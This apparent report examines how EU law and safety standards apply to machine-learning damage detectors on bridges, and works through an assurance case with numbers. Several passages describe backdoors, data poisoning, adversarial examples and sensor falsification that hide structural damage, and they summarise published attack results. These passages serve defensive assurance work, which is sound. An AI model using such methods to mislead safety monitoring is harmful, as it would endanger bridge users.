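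One passage in the draft guidelines supports this reading. It treats a system as a safety component if it detects the need for maintenance or inspections "which, if not conducted, may directly lead to a risk" to the infrastructure and to people. The example given is an AI system that detects whether physical parts are worn. Most of the detectors in the research literature similarly detect whether parts are cracked.

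Elsewhere in the same document, the European Commission lists predictive maintenance for roads as an example that is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the road can operate safely without it. The guidelines also exclude systems that only inform or support people, and they advise considering whether a backup could prevent the harm. On its AI Act website, the Commission applies similar reasoning to robots that patrol heating plants. It concludes that they have no safety function because they can only detect problems and can't intervene, and a damage detector that sends an alarm to an engineer also only detects problems.

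These examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission excludes predictive maintenance because the infrastructure can function without it, but includes the heavy-object detector, which it compares to an emergency button, even though it calls the detector "not needed for managing bridges and quays". The best explanation is probably how soon an error would cause harm. If the heavy-object detector misses an overloaded lorry, the bridge may collapse within seconds, whereas an inspector may still find a crack that a damage detector has missed.

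If that is right, the classification depends on what the owner does with the output. A detector that supplements two-yearly inspections is probably not high-risk, but one that closes a bridge automatically probably is, as is one whose readings are the main reason for keeping a doubtful bridge open. Having an engineer approve every decision would not by itself change the classification, because under the guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list of high-risk uses. A supplier could still claim an exemption for a system that only does preparatory work for a person's assessment, but it would have to document its reasons and register the system.

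The supplier also has some control over the classification, which starts from the intended purpose the supplier declares. Marketing a detector as a tool for planning maintenance might keep it out of the high-risk category. If the owner later uses it to justify keeping a weak bridge open, the owner may become the "provider" in law and take on the supplier's duties. The original supplier would then normally have to share technical documentation and known failure modes, but the amended Act exempts it if it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. An owner could therefore have to show that a network resists attack but lack the information needed to test it properly.

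The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the new definition of a safety component became law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026 and expects market surveillance authorities to start from its reading. An owner who wants to rely on a detector would be wise to plan for the high-risk rules whichever reading prevails.

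### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout its life. The 2026 amendment did not change this article.

To meet the robustness requirement, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. For a bridge, these would include a broken accelerometer and, on a reasonable reading, a hard frost. Suppliers may use backups to achieve this. If the system keeps learning in use, suppliers must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later ones. A novelty detector that regularly relearns its healthy baseline has a similar weakness, because it could come to treat slowly developing damage as normal.

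Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. The system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the supplier has to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, which the article names:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components that the supplier uses in training
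- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

This list covers nearly all the attacks researchers have tried on damage detectors. CEA-List's backdoor on the metal plate is a case of poisoning, and the altered curves from the Los Alamos frame are adversarial examples. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" applies less clearly to the insiders whom Champneys and colleagues considered the main threat to the model. An employee who retrains a network with poisoned data may have had permission to use every file involved. A court might decide that the permission didn't extend to sabotage, but the wording is ambiguous.

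The article gives no perturbation budget, list of attacks or pass mark, though these can decide the result. The best-defended bridge model that Yang and colleagues tested got most records right under one attack but only about a quarter right under another. A supplier could truthfully report only the first result, giving the owner a much better impression of the model than the second would.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested and that the user can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect them. An owner can therefore ask for test results under attack as well as ordinary accuracy. The value of those results depends on which tests the supplier chose, and for infrastructure the supplier also assesses its own compliance. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently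 involve an outside assessment body.

### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Article 15 therefore does not yet bind any supplier of damage detectors.

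According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, detectors already in use before December 2027 stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. Many bridge owners are public authorities, so the 2030 deadline will often apply. It isn't obvious what counts as a significant design change for a learned detector. After a repair, engineers may have to retrain the network on the bridge's new healthy condition, which leaves the network's structure the same but can change every weight in it.

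Suppliers were supposed to have harmonised standards to follow by now. These European technical standards explain what "appropriate" means in practice, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others, including those for robustness and cybersecurity.

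A quality management standard can require a supplier to plan tests and keep records, but it cannot establish how large an attack a bridge detector should withstand. The missing robustness standard may not establish this either, because it has to cover every kind of high-risk AI, from exam marking to gas supply. Someone who knows bridges will probably still have to set that limit.

### Robustness standards and cybersecurity rules

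The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys three ways to assess it: statistics on test data, mathematical proof, and trials judged by experts. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use proof and describes properties an engineer can try to prove, such as stability (the output stays the same throughout a stated range of inputs) and sensitivity (how much the output varies within that range).

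The engineer still has to choose the range of inputs. A proof that the network is stable conforms to the method even if that range is very small, so an owner learns little from "tested according to ISO/IEC 24029" without also knowing the range and the result.

NIST publishes a voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, most recently revised in 2025. For models that classify or predict, it separates evasion (misleading a finished model), poisoning and attacks on privacy. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, such as control over training data or the ability to query the model. An owner can use these categories to find gaps in a supplier's testing. For example, a supplier who has tested only white-box evasion has not tested for a poisoned baseline. NIST warns that existing defences have limits.

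Cybersecurity rules protect the systems around the model. The EU's NIS2 directive covers railway infrastructure managers, many road authorities and, regardless of size, any organisation that a member state has identified as critical. These organisations must manage risks to their networks, including those from suppliers, and give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Good access control would make it much harder to alter records between the sensors and the detector, but it would not stop someone from placing an object on the structure. Staff also can't report an attack that they have mistaken for a healthy reading.

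The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts, and most of its duties start in December 2027. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. An owner should therefore check whether the declaration covers adversarial examples and poisoned data, or only matters such as passwords and updates. This provision doesn't extend to accuracy or to robustness against frost and broken sensors.

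Laflamme and colleagues identify a related risk in structural monitoring, the difficulty of verifying that an AI system's output is authentic and intact. They list it separately from misdiagnosis by a model that nobody can interpret. The distinction is useful because ordinary cybersecurity can protect a label from tampering after the network has produced it, but does not affect whether the label was right.

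### How aviation gives credit for monitoring

Aviation has a procedure, which bridge inspection lacks, for letting monitoring change or replace a maintenance task. Helicopters carry systems that monitor vibration in gearboxes and rotors, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has guidance on when an operator may rely on them in this way. To get what the agency calls a maintenance "credit", the applicant first assesses how serious the consequences of a monitoring failure would be, then supplies evidence in proportion, and usually introduces the change under supervision in service. The industry body SAE International also has a guideline for structural monitoring on fixed-wing aircraft, ARP6461.

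Aircraft engineers also customarily rate an inspection method by the crack size it detects with a probability of at least 90%, at 95% confidence. If every test crack is about the same size, 29 detections in 29 independent trials are just enough to show this. No bridge rule described here sets such a figure for a learned detector. The aviation figure measures detection without tampering, so a method could meet it and still fail when someone tampers with the signal.

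The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed guidance in 2024 on machine learning systems that assist people or work with them. Applicants must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test whether small input changes or adverse conditions disrupt its output. EASA also asks them to assess security risks specific to AI. In late 2025, it began consulting on more formal guidance. EASA's guidance is more specific than Article 15, but it doesn't prescribe a perturbation budget either.

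Aviation's best-known numerical limit, which applies to whole systems, is that a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Manufacturers therefore rely on careful design and independent backups, so that one faulty component can't cause a disaster. The equivalent for a bridge would be ensuring that one wrong label from a detector can't leave the bridge open when it should be closed.

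The AI Act leaves aviation largely to its own regulators. Under *Article 108*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's high-risk requirements. Aviation therefore has an authority that can turn general requirements into tests for a known type of aircraft. Bridge owners have no such authority for learned detectors. They also lack fleets of identical structures, where evidence from one could apply to the rest.

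### The requirements side by side

| Document | Binding? | What it asks about robustness | Numerical threshold for robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Bridge Inspection Standards | Yes | Nothing specific to detectors; a qualified person must inspect | None |
| DIN 1076 | On German road authorities that have adopted it | Nothing specific to detectors; engineers inspect at close range | None |
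| Italian bridge guidelines | For the owners they cover | Monitoring for the highest class, but no attack test | None |
| Florida milestone inspections | Yes | Nothing specific to detectors | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 for Annex III uses, if high-risk | Resilience to faults, adversarial examples and poisoning | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | No | Methods for measuring or proving robustness | None; the user chooses the range |
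| NIST taxonomy | No | Common terms for attacks and defences | None |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Security of networks and suppliers | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from December 2027 | Security of digital products | None |
| FAA guidance on monitoring credit | No, but a recognised route to approval | Evidence in proportion to the consequences of failure | None for attacks |
| EASA machine-learning guidance | No | Stability, adverse conditions and AI-specific security risks | None |

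## What an assurance case for a learned damage detector would have to show

None of these rules and standards sets a figure for how well a damage detector must perform under attack, so an owner who wants to rely on a detector has to derive the figures from what could go wrong on a particular bridge. The weight limit on the bridge at Bad Schandau is an example of the kind of decision involved. *Potential stress corrosion cracking* reports that engineers installed permanent monitoring to detect future tendon damage, and that their approach allowed them to relax the restrictions step by step. Particle.news' *Bad Schandau Elbe Bridge Raises Vehicle Limit to 30 Tonnes* reports that Saxony later raised the limit from 7.5 to 30 tonnes, with vehicles at least 50 m apart. Officials may lower it again if the monitoring detects a change. Neither account mentions a learned detector.

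Suppose the owner of a similar bridge wants to add a learned damage detector. The bridge is ageing prestressed concrete, with a weight limit and a first natural frequency of 2 Hz. Once an hour, a trained model predicts that frequency from the temperature, and the detector raises an alarm if the measured value is too far below the prediction. An engineer then decides whether the bridge stays open. The figures for this bridge are assumptions that a real owner would have to replace.

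### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim about the system, which an argument breaks into smaller claims until a test or measurement can support each one. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes this claim-argument-evidence form and adds that assumptions which need justifying become claims too. British nuclear operators have to produce such cases by law. The international definition quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) calls an assurance case a "reasoned, auditable artefact", so an outsider must be able to check it.

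For the example bridge, the top claim could be that relying on the detector adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of collapse. That claim would depend on smaller ones, such as that the detector finds serious damage in time and that the engineer receives the alarm and acts on it. Test results from other structures could support the claim about detection, but only with an argument for why they apply to this bridge. Published accuracy figures usually lack that argument. For example, the 98.6% accuracy comes from the Los Alamos laboratory frame, and nothing yet shows that it applies to a concrete bridge.

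*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a full procedure for building the part of the case that concerns the model. Its six stages are defining the model's role, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for the corresponding part of the argument. The people who verify the model must work independently of its developers, who must not see the verification data.

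AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. SACE, later guidance from the same team, covers the whole system in eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. On the example bridge, that system includes the weight limit, the engineer and the means of closing the road. AMLAS also concentrates on supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. Many bridge detectors learn only from healthy records, so an owner would have to adapt AMLAS, above all the part that tests for missed damage.

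*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sorts the evidence for an assurance case into four categories and analyses what each contributes to the argument. A case can look complete and still contain missing evidence or faulty reasoning, which *E-LENS* (2025) calls "assurance weakeners". One example would be inferring from high accuracy that a detector resists attack, and another would be leaving out weather conditions in which nobody tested it.

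### How much damage the detector may miss

In the most dangerous sequence of events, serious damage develops, the detector stays silent, the engineer keeps the bridge open and it collapses. Let d be the probability that serious damage develops in a given year, m the probability that the detector fails to raise an alarm in time, and c the probability that missed damage then leads to a collapse. If t is the yearly collapse probability that the owner will accept from this sequence, then

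d × m × c ≤ t, so m ≤ t/(dc)

If d is 1 in 100, c is 10% and t is 1 in 100,000, the detector may miss at most 1% of serious damage.

Other safeguards can relax this limit greatly. If a second monitoring system catches nine in ten of the cases that the detector misses, c falls to 1% and the detector may miss 10%. Hawkins and colleagues advise that backups without machine learning can reduce what engineers have to prove about the model. But the backup has to fail for different reasons than the detector. A visual inspection adds little protection against broken tendons inside the concrete, as in Dresden, and a second detector doesn't protect against falsified temperature readings if it relies on the same thermometer.

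Attacks alone can use up almost all of the 1% allowance for missed damage if there is a 1% chance that someone is trying to hide damage when it occurs and the attack nearly always works. Suppose the owner reserves half the allowance, 0.5%, for attacks and puts the chance of one at 5%. An attack may then succeed at most 10% of the time. No defence tested on structural data has come close to that against the strongest attack. The best bridge model that Yang and colleagues trained gave a wrong label about 75% of the time under the Carlini-Wagner attack, although some of those errors only confused one degree of damage with another.

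### How many false alarms the owner can handle

The limit on false alarms depends on how many the staff can investigate properly. If they can manage four a year, the hourly detector can raise false alarms on no more than about 0.046% of healthy records. Engineers can test this fairly quickly because a healthy bridge constantly produces healthy records. If false alarms occur independently, nine months without one shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below four a year. The test should still last at least a full year, since nine months could miss the winter.

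The alarm threshold that balances the two kinds of error can also be recalculated as new data arrive, as Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) do in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*. At each step, their method updates the probabilities of the bridge's possible states, simulates future measurements and chooses the threshold with the lowest expected total cost of failures and closures. It recommends closing the bridge when the predicted risk of failure reaches that threshold. They tested the method on a fracturing steel truss member and a rupturing stay cable. They also give a theoretical result that the adaptive threshold does no worse than any fixed one.

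Letting the method choose its threshold suits an ageing bridge, where the same reading should cause more concern as the structure deteriorates, but it also makes assurance harder. The method accounts for measurement noise, weather and errors in the model, but falsified data could distort both the estimated risk and the threshold. The rate of missed damage also changes with the threshold, so engineers would have to show that this rate stays within the limit for every threshold the method might choose.

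### A budget that starts from the attacker's reach

Champneys and colleagues identified the sensors, the stored data and the model as places where an attacker could interfere. For the example bridge, the assurance case should use these to specify possible attackers and the access each has, such as a stranger who can reach the deck but not the locked cabinets, a technician who can tamper with one instrument, and a supplier who trains the model. Each can do something different, so one perturbation budget will not cover all of them.

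Hawkins and colleagues consider a budget meaningful only when it is expressed in terms of the application, such as steering angles. For a bridge, it would be expressed as a change in a measured quantity, and then as the amount of damage an attacker could hide with that change. Suppose the technician can make a thermometer read up to 10 °C too warm. If the bridge's frequency falls by 0.1% per degree of warming, as the Z24's first frequency did, a 10 °C error lowers the predicted frequency by 0.02 Hz. Damage that lowered the actual frequency by the same amount would then look normal.

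The limits on missed damage and false alarms determine how much this matters. Let s be the scatter of the frequency after temperature correction, here 0.01 Hz, and suppose that it follows a bell curve. An alarm threshold of 3.3s, or 0.033 Hz, gives about four false alarms a year. To trigger an alarm on 99% of records despite an attack of size ε, damage has to lower the frequency by at least

D = 3.3s + 2.33s + ε

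Without an attack, D is 0.056 Hz, which corresponds to a uniform stiffness loss of about 5.6%. With the false thermometer, it rises to 0.076 Hz, or about 7.5%. If a comparison with a nearby weather station limits the thermometer error to 2 °C, D falls to 0.060 Hz, or about 5.9%. This check removes most of this attacker's advantage without changing the model.

Even without an attack, this detector needs a frequency change of 2.8% to detect damage. When engineers broke tendons in the Z24 bridge, none of its measured frequencies changed by more than about 0.6%. The owner therefore could not honestly claim that the detector would find tendon breaks, the most feared damage on a prestressed bridge. The assurance case would have to limit the detector's role to finding larger losses of stiffness and include another method, such as acoustic sensors, to detect tendon breaks.

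### Testing, changes and doubtful data

An independent team should attack the finished detector with full knowledge of the model and its defences. AMLAS requires independent verification under adverse conditions but doesn't require attackers who know the defence. This report adds that requirement because past defences have failed once researchers designed attacks for them. The testers should have only the physical access assumed in the case for each attacker, and should report damage that an attack hides from the detector separately from other errors. They could test a copy of the detector running alongside the real system.

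Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage to be repeated whenever engineers update the model. Replacing a sensor can also call for new tests. If a new accelerometer reads 5% higher than the old one, the natural frequency stays the same, but every raw reading changes by about as much, relative to the vibration, as in the largest attacks that Yang and colleagues tested. A network that works from raw readings would need new tests, while the frequency detector might need only a calibration check. Retraining could include damage in the new healthy baseline, so the owner could require an inspection before accepting it and keep the old baseline for comparison.

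The detector also needs a way to recognise data it can't judge. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a safety case for an automotive system, SMIRK, that includes a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. It also describes certification processes in which such monitoring during use can trigger a new safety evaluation. If the example bridge spends 2% of the year, about a week, in weather outside the training data, the owner can't assume that the detector works that week, and it could miss any damage that has to be found then. If damage is equally likely at any time of year, that week accounts for 2% of it, twice the 1% limit for the whole year.

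Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which can hand control back to its driver when it meets such conditions. A bridge has no equally simple safe response. Anyone who can disturb a sensor could stop the traffic if the bridge closed at once, but an attacker could disable the monitoring if it stayed open indefinitely. A staged response avoids both problems: doubtful data never counts as "healthy", an engineer investigates within a day, and the weight limit falls if reliable data has not returned by a set deadline. That deadline should depend on how long the bridge would remain safe if damage were developing.

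The table separates what published guidance already contains from what follows only from the hazard on the example bridge. No source sets the figures.

| Requirement | On the example bridge | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stated role | Advises an engineer; detects stiffness losses above 7.5%, not tendon breaks | Hawkins and colleagues for stating the role; content derived |
| Limit on missed damage | 1%, or 10% with an independent backup | Hawkins and colleagues for setting error rates; figures derived |
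| Limit on false alarms | Four a year | Hawkins and colleagues for setting error rates; figure derived |
| Named attackers and access | Stranger on the deck, technician, supplier | Adapted from Champneys and colleagues |
| Budget in physical units | Thermometer error of up to 10 °C, or 0.02 Hz | Hawkins and colleagues for meaningful units; figures derived |
| Independent attackers who know the defence | Full knowledge of the model, limited physical access | Independence from Hawkins and colleagues; the rest derived from research on failed defences |
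| Checks after changes | New tests after retraining or sensor replacement | Hawkins and colleagues for model updates; sensor rule derived |
| Safe response to doubtful data | Investigation within a day, then a lower weight limit | Hawkins and colleagues for having a fallback; steps derived |

### Why 300 damaged cases are so hard to find

Suppose a detector misses nothing in n independent cases of damage. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

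p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which doctors know as the rule of three, works well when n is more than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it has had no complications so far.

To show that a detector misses less than 1% of damage, engineers therefore need about 300 cases without a miss, or about 473 with one miss. With an independent backup, the limit is 10%, which requires only 29 cases without a miss. Aircraft engineers use the same number to show a 90% detection rate.

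The Los Alamos detector missed none of about 240 damaged test records. If these were independent cases, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1.25%. But they come from only eight damage states, and a detector that recognises one record of a state will probably recognise the others. Counting each state as one case raises the bound to 31%. Even eight cases may be too many, because all eight states represent the same kind of damage. Champneys and colleagues list five bumper gaps, and the other three states repeat two of those gaps with an added mass. Counting all eight states as one case would give a bound of 95%.

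The truth probably lies somewhere between 240 cases and eight. With k records per state and a correlation ρ between the errors in any two of them, statisticians often estimate the number of independent cases as

n_eff = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With about 30 records per state, the 240 records are equivalent to about 62 independent cases if the correlation is 0.1, which gives a bound of 4.8%, and to about 15 if it is 0.5, which gives a bound of nearly 18%. Because the detector missed nothing, an owner cannot estimate the correlation between its misses directly from the data, and a low bound obtained by choosing a low correlation would depend largely on that assumption.

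The rule also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the damage the bridge might suffer. Bumpers on an aluminium frame are not such a sample. If one attack fails in all 300 test cases, the result bounds the success rate of that attack only, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

In monitoring, sensors observe the same crack repeatedly as it grows. Laflamme and colleagues note that these linked observations violate the independence assumed by the usual methods for estimating the probability of detection, but report that newer methods can handle this. These methods can use the size of the damage as well as the yes-or-no result, so a growing crack provides more information than a single case. However, observations of one growing crack still cover only one kind of damage.

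### What simulation, deliberate damage and fleets can add

A simulation can produce thousands of damaged cases, but they all share the mistakes in the computer model. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, show how to combine other information with a test that found no failures. Their Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Suppose the prior treats all miss rates as equally likely, and engineers judge their simulations to be worth w real cases without a miss. After n real cases without a miss, the 95% bound is

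p = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + w + 1))

With eight real cases and no simulation, the bound is 28%. If engineers count 1,000 clean simulated cases as 100 real ones, it falls to 2.7%. If they count them as ten, it is 15%. The bound depends almost entirely on how far the engineers trust the simulator, so they need evidence to justify that trust. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a simulator may need separate assurance.

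Winkler and colleagues caution against using the 95% bound as the best estimate, because a deliberately pessimistic figure can lead to poor decisions. In the case without simulation, the bound on the miss rate is 28%, but the average under the same assumptions is 10%. An owner deciding whether monitoring is worth its cost should use the average, while one who wants to cancel inspections because of the detector should look at the bound.

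Physics can also reduce the need for damaged cases if the detector is simple. The 5.6% figure for the example bridge came from the scatter of healthy records and a formula linking stiffness to frequency, without any damage tests. Engineers would then need damaged cases mainly to check the formula. That check is essential, since one frequency of the Champangshiehl bridge rose during damage tests although theory predicted a fall. A deep network that works from raw vibration has no comparable formula, so the owner must rely much more on damaged cases.

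Deliberately damaging a bridge provides the most convincing cases, but very few of them. Several damage steps on one bridge share its materials, sensors and weather, so they are not fully independent. If each bridge awaiting demolition yielded three reasonably independent cases, researchers would need 100 bridges to reach 300. Research bridges could help because engineers can plan the measurements from the start. heise online's *Bautzen* describes OpenLAB, a prestressed concrete research bridge in Saxony with more than 200 sensors, whose data engineers plan to analyse with AI. Researchers could also use a site like this for attack trials that no owner would allow on a busy road.

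Pooling data from many bridges is a good way to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, but a slow way to measure how often it misses damage. Saxony identified 19 bridges similar in construction to the collapsed Carola Bridge, according to the Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Infrastruktur und Landesentwicklung. If each had a 1% chance of developing serious damage in a year, the group would produce about one case every five years and take nearly 1,600 years to reach 300. A pool of 10,000 bridges would produce 300 cases in about three years, but the bridges would differ so much that detecting damage on one might be little evidence that the detector would work on another.

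Owners would also have to share their data. Laflamme and colleagues report that monitoring data often stay within one organisation because they are sensitive, and that the field has no common standard for formatting and maintaining public data. They suggest federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without handing over their records. This would help with privacy, but every participant could influence the model, so the assurance case would have to treat each one as a possible source of poisoned data.

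### Protecting the data around the model

Some attacks can be stopped outside the model. A sensor can attach to each reading an authentication code calculated from the reading, the time, a running counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. Because the counter never repeats, an attacker can't send last year's healthy record in place of today's. The code doesn't help if someone warms the thermometer by hand, places an object on the deck or steals the key.

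A second, separate measurement can expose some of those attacks. Suppose that accelerometers and strain gauges on the example bridge each measure its frequency with an independent error of 0.002 Hz. Weather changes both results equally, so it mostly cancels out of their difference, which scatters by only about 0.0028 Hz. If someone falsifies one set by 0.0035 Hz, a single record won't reveal it. But an attacker hiding damage has to keep falsifying the readings, and averaging 24 hourly differences reduces the scatter to about 0.0006 Hz, about a sixth of the false shift.

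The owner can also test the whole chain with a known load. If a lorry of known weight crosses at a time only the owner knows, working sensors should record the expected strain at that moment. A replayed recording would not contain that strain. The test would also catch a dead sensor, but not an attack that changes only the model's answer.

Smarsly combines checks like these in a "digital immune system" that covers structural damage, faults in the monitoring system and cyberattacks. The fast "innate" layer applies simple tests, such as comparing redundant sensors, and can isolate a suspect sensor at once. The slower "adaptive" layer learns patterns from confirmed events and records which responses worked. The useful idea for an owner is to ask whether the bridge, the sensor or an attacker caused a strange reading.

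Smarsly illustrates the design with a laboratory system of four wireless sensor nodes, in which one accelerometer has a constant error. The innate layer detects the error, the adaptive layer diagnoses it, and the system replaces the faulty readings with estimates from other sensors. A constant offset is one of the easier faults to find. Replacing the readings could also hide real damage, because a crack near one sensor may make its readings differ from the rest. An attacker who controlled most of the sensors could make the system isolate the last uncompromised one.

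The design is still a specification. Smarsly reports no implemented system, field trial or error rates in the longer paper, and claims no validated field deployment in the shorter conference paper, *A reference architecture for digital immune systems* (2026). The longer paper's formal logic can help developers check whether a system has the right parts, but not whether those parts detect attacks. Smarsly also warns of "digital allergies", in which the system overreacts to harmless changes such as weather. Smarsly leaves the design of fail-safe states to later work, but an assurance case for the example bridge would need both those states and the error rates.

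The design also has a gap in its handling of physical triggers. It treats external actions on the structure as relevant only if they cause damage or a monitoring fault. The object in the CEA-List experiment activated a backdoor in the model without causing either.

### Which protection should come first

An owner with a limited budget could harden the model, secure the data path or restrict the detector to giving advice. A hardened model can resist a false input whatever route the input took, including through the structure itself. But in tests so far, hardening has made detectors less accurate on ordinary data. Adversarial training also needs records from damaged structures, and Champneys and colleagues expect the scarcity of these records to limit its use in structural monitoring. They see some promise in generative models, which learn what whole records look like and might recognise an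 implausible one.

Securing the data path protects against accidents as well as attacks, and engineers can test much of this protection without a damaged bridge. On the example bridge, the weather-station check cut the attacker's influence from 0.02 Hz to 0.004 Hz. However, securing the data path does not correct flaws in the model. Authentic data will still produce a wrong answer if a supplier has planted a backdoor or if the detector never learned the effects of frost.

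Keeping the detector advisory limits the effects of its errors, but less than one might expect. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Missed damage is especially hard for engineers to correct, because without an alarm they may have no reason to look. On the example bridge, the "healthy" readings are also part of the reason for keeping the road open. The detector is advisory only if inspections continue at the same intervals and the structural calculations justify keeping the bridge open without it.

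For this bridge, it makes most sense to start with a restricted role and an independent backup, because they reduce the number of damaged cases needed from about 300 to 29. Securing the data path should come next because its effect is easy to measure. Hardening the model is worth trying, but the owner shouldn't yet count on it in the argument. If the main suspect is the supplier, the owner should instead start by checking where the training data came from and having someone else retrain the model or test it for backdoors.

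### Open design or secrecy

Independent testers can examine a detector properly only if they know how it works. Champneys and colleagues suggest that authorities could require transparent designs to keep substandard or malicious products off the market. But they point out that transparency makes white-box attacks easier and that companies often have commercial reasons to avoid it.

Keeping a detector's weights secret has measurable value. Under the iterative attack, the undefended bridge model that Yang and colleagues tested got nearly three times as many records right when the attacker didn't know its weights as when the attacker did. A supplier could reasonably argue that publishing the weights would remove that protection.

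The usual argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows everything except the key. The owner can replace a leaked key within minutes. Replacing a leaked neural network means retraining and retesting it, and attacks designed for the old network may still work on the new one. Secrecy is therefore a poor basis for the safety argument, but suppliers also have good reason not to publish the weights. Secrecy does little against the insiders whom Champneys and colleagues consider the main threat to the model, since they may already have access to it, and it most reliably excludes independent reviewers.

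The supplier could publish the method, the test procedure and the results, including failures, and give the weights, the alarm threshold and the training data only to independent testers under a confidentiality agreement. The assurance case would then rely on the results of white-box tests and treat secrecy as extra protection that might be lost. For a simple frequency detector, full publication would add little risk, because an attacker who knows the rule still has to falsify a frequency or a temperature that the owner can measure separately.

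Smarsly calls for open reference implementations and shared benchmark data so that researchers can compare designs. Open code would let more people find mistakes, and small authorities could use it without having to trust a single supplier. But if many bridges ran the same software, an attack developed on one might work on others. Owners would still have to test the detector with each bridge's own sensors, baseline and threshold.
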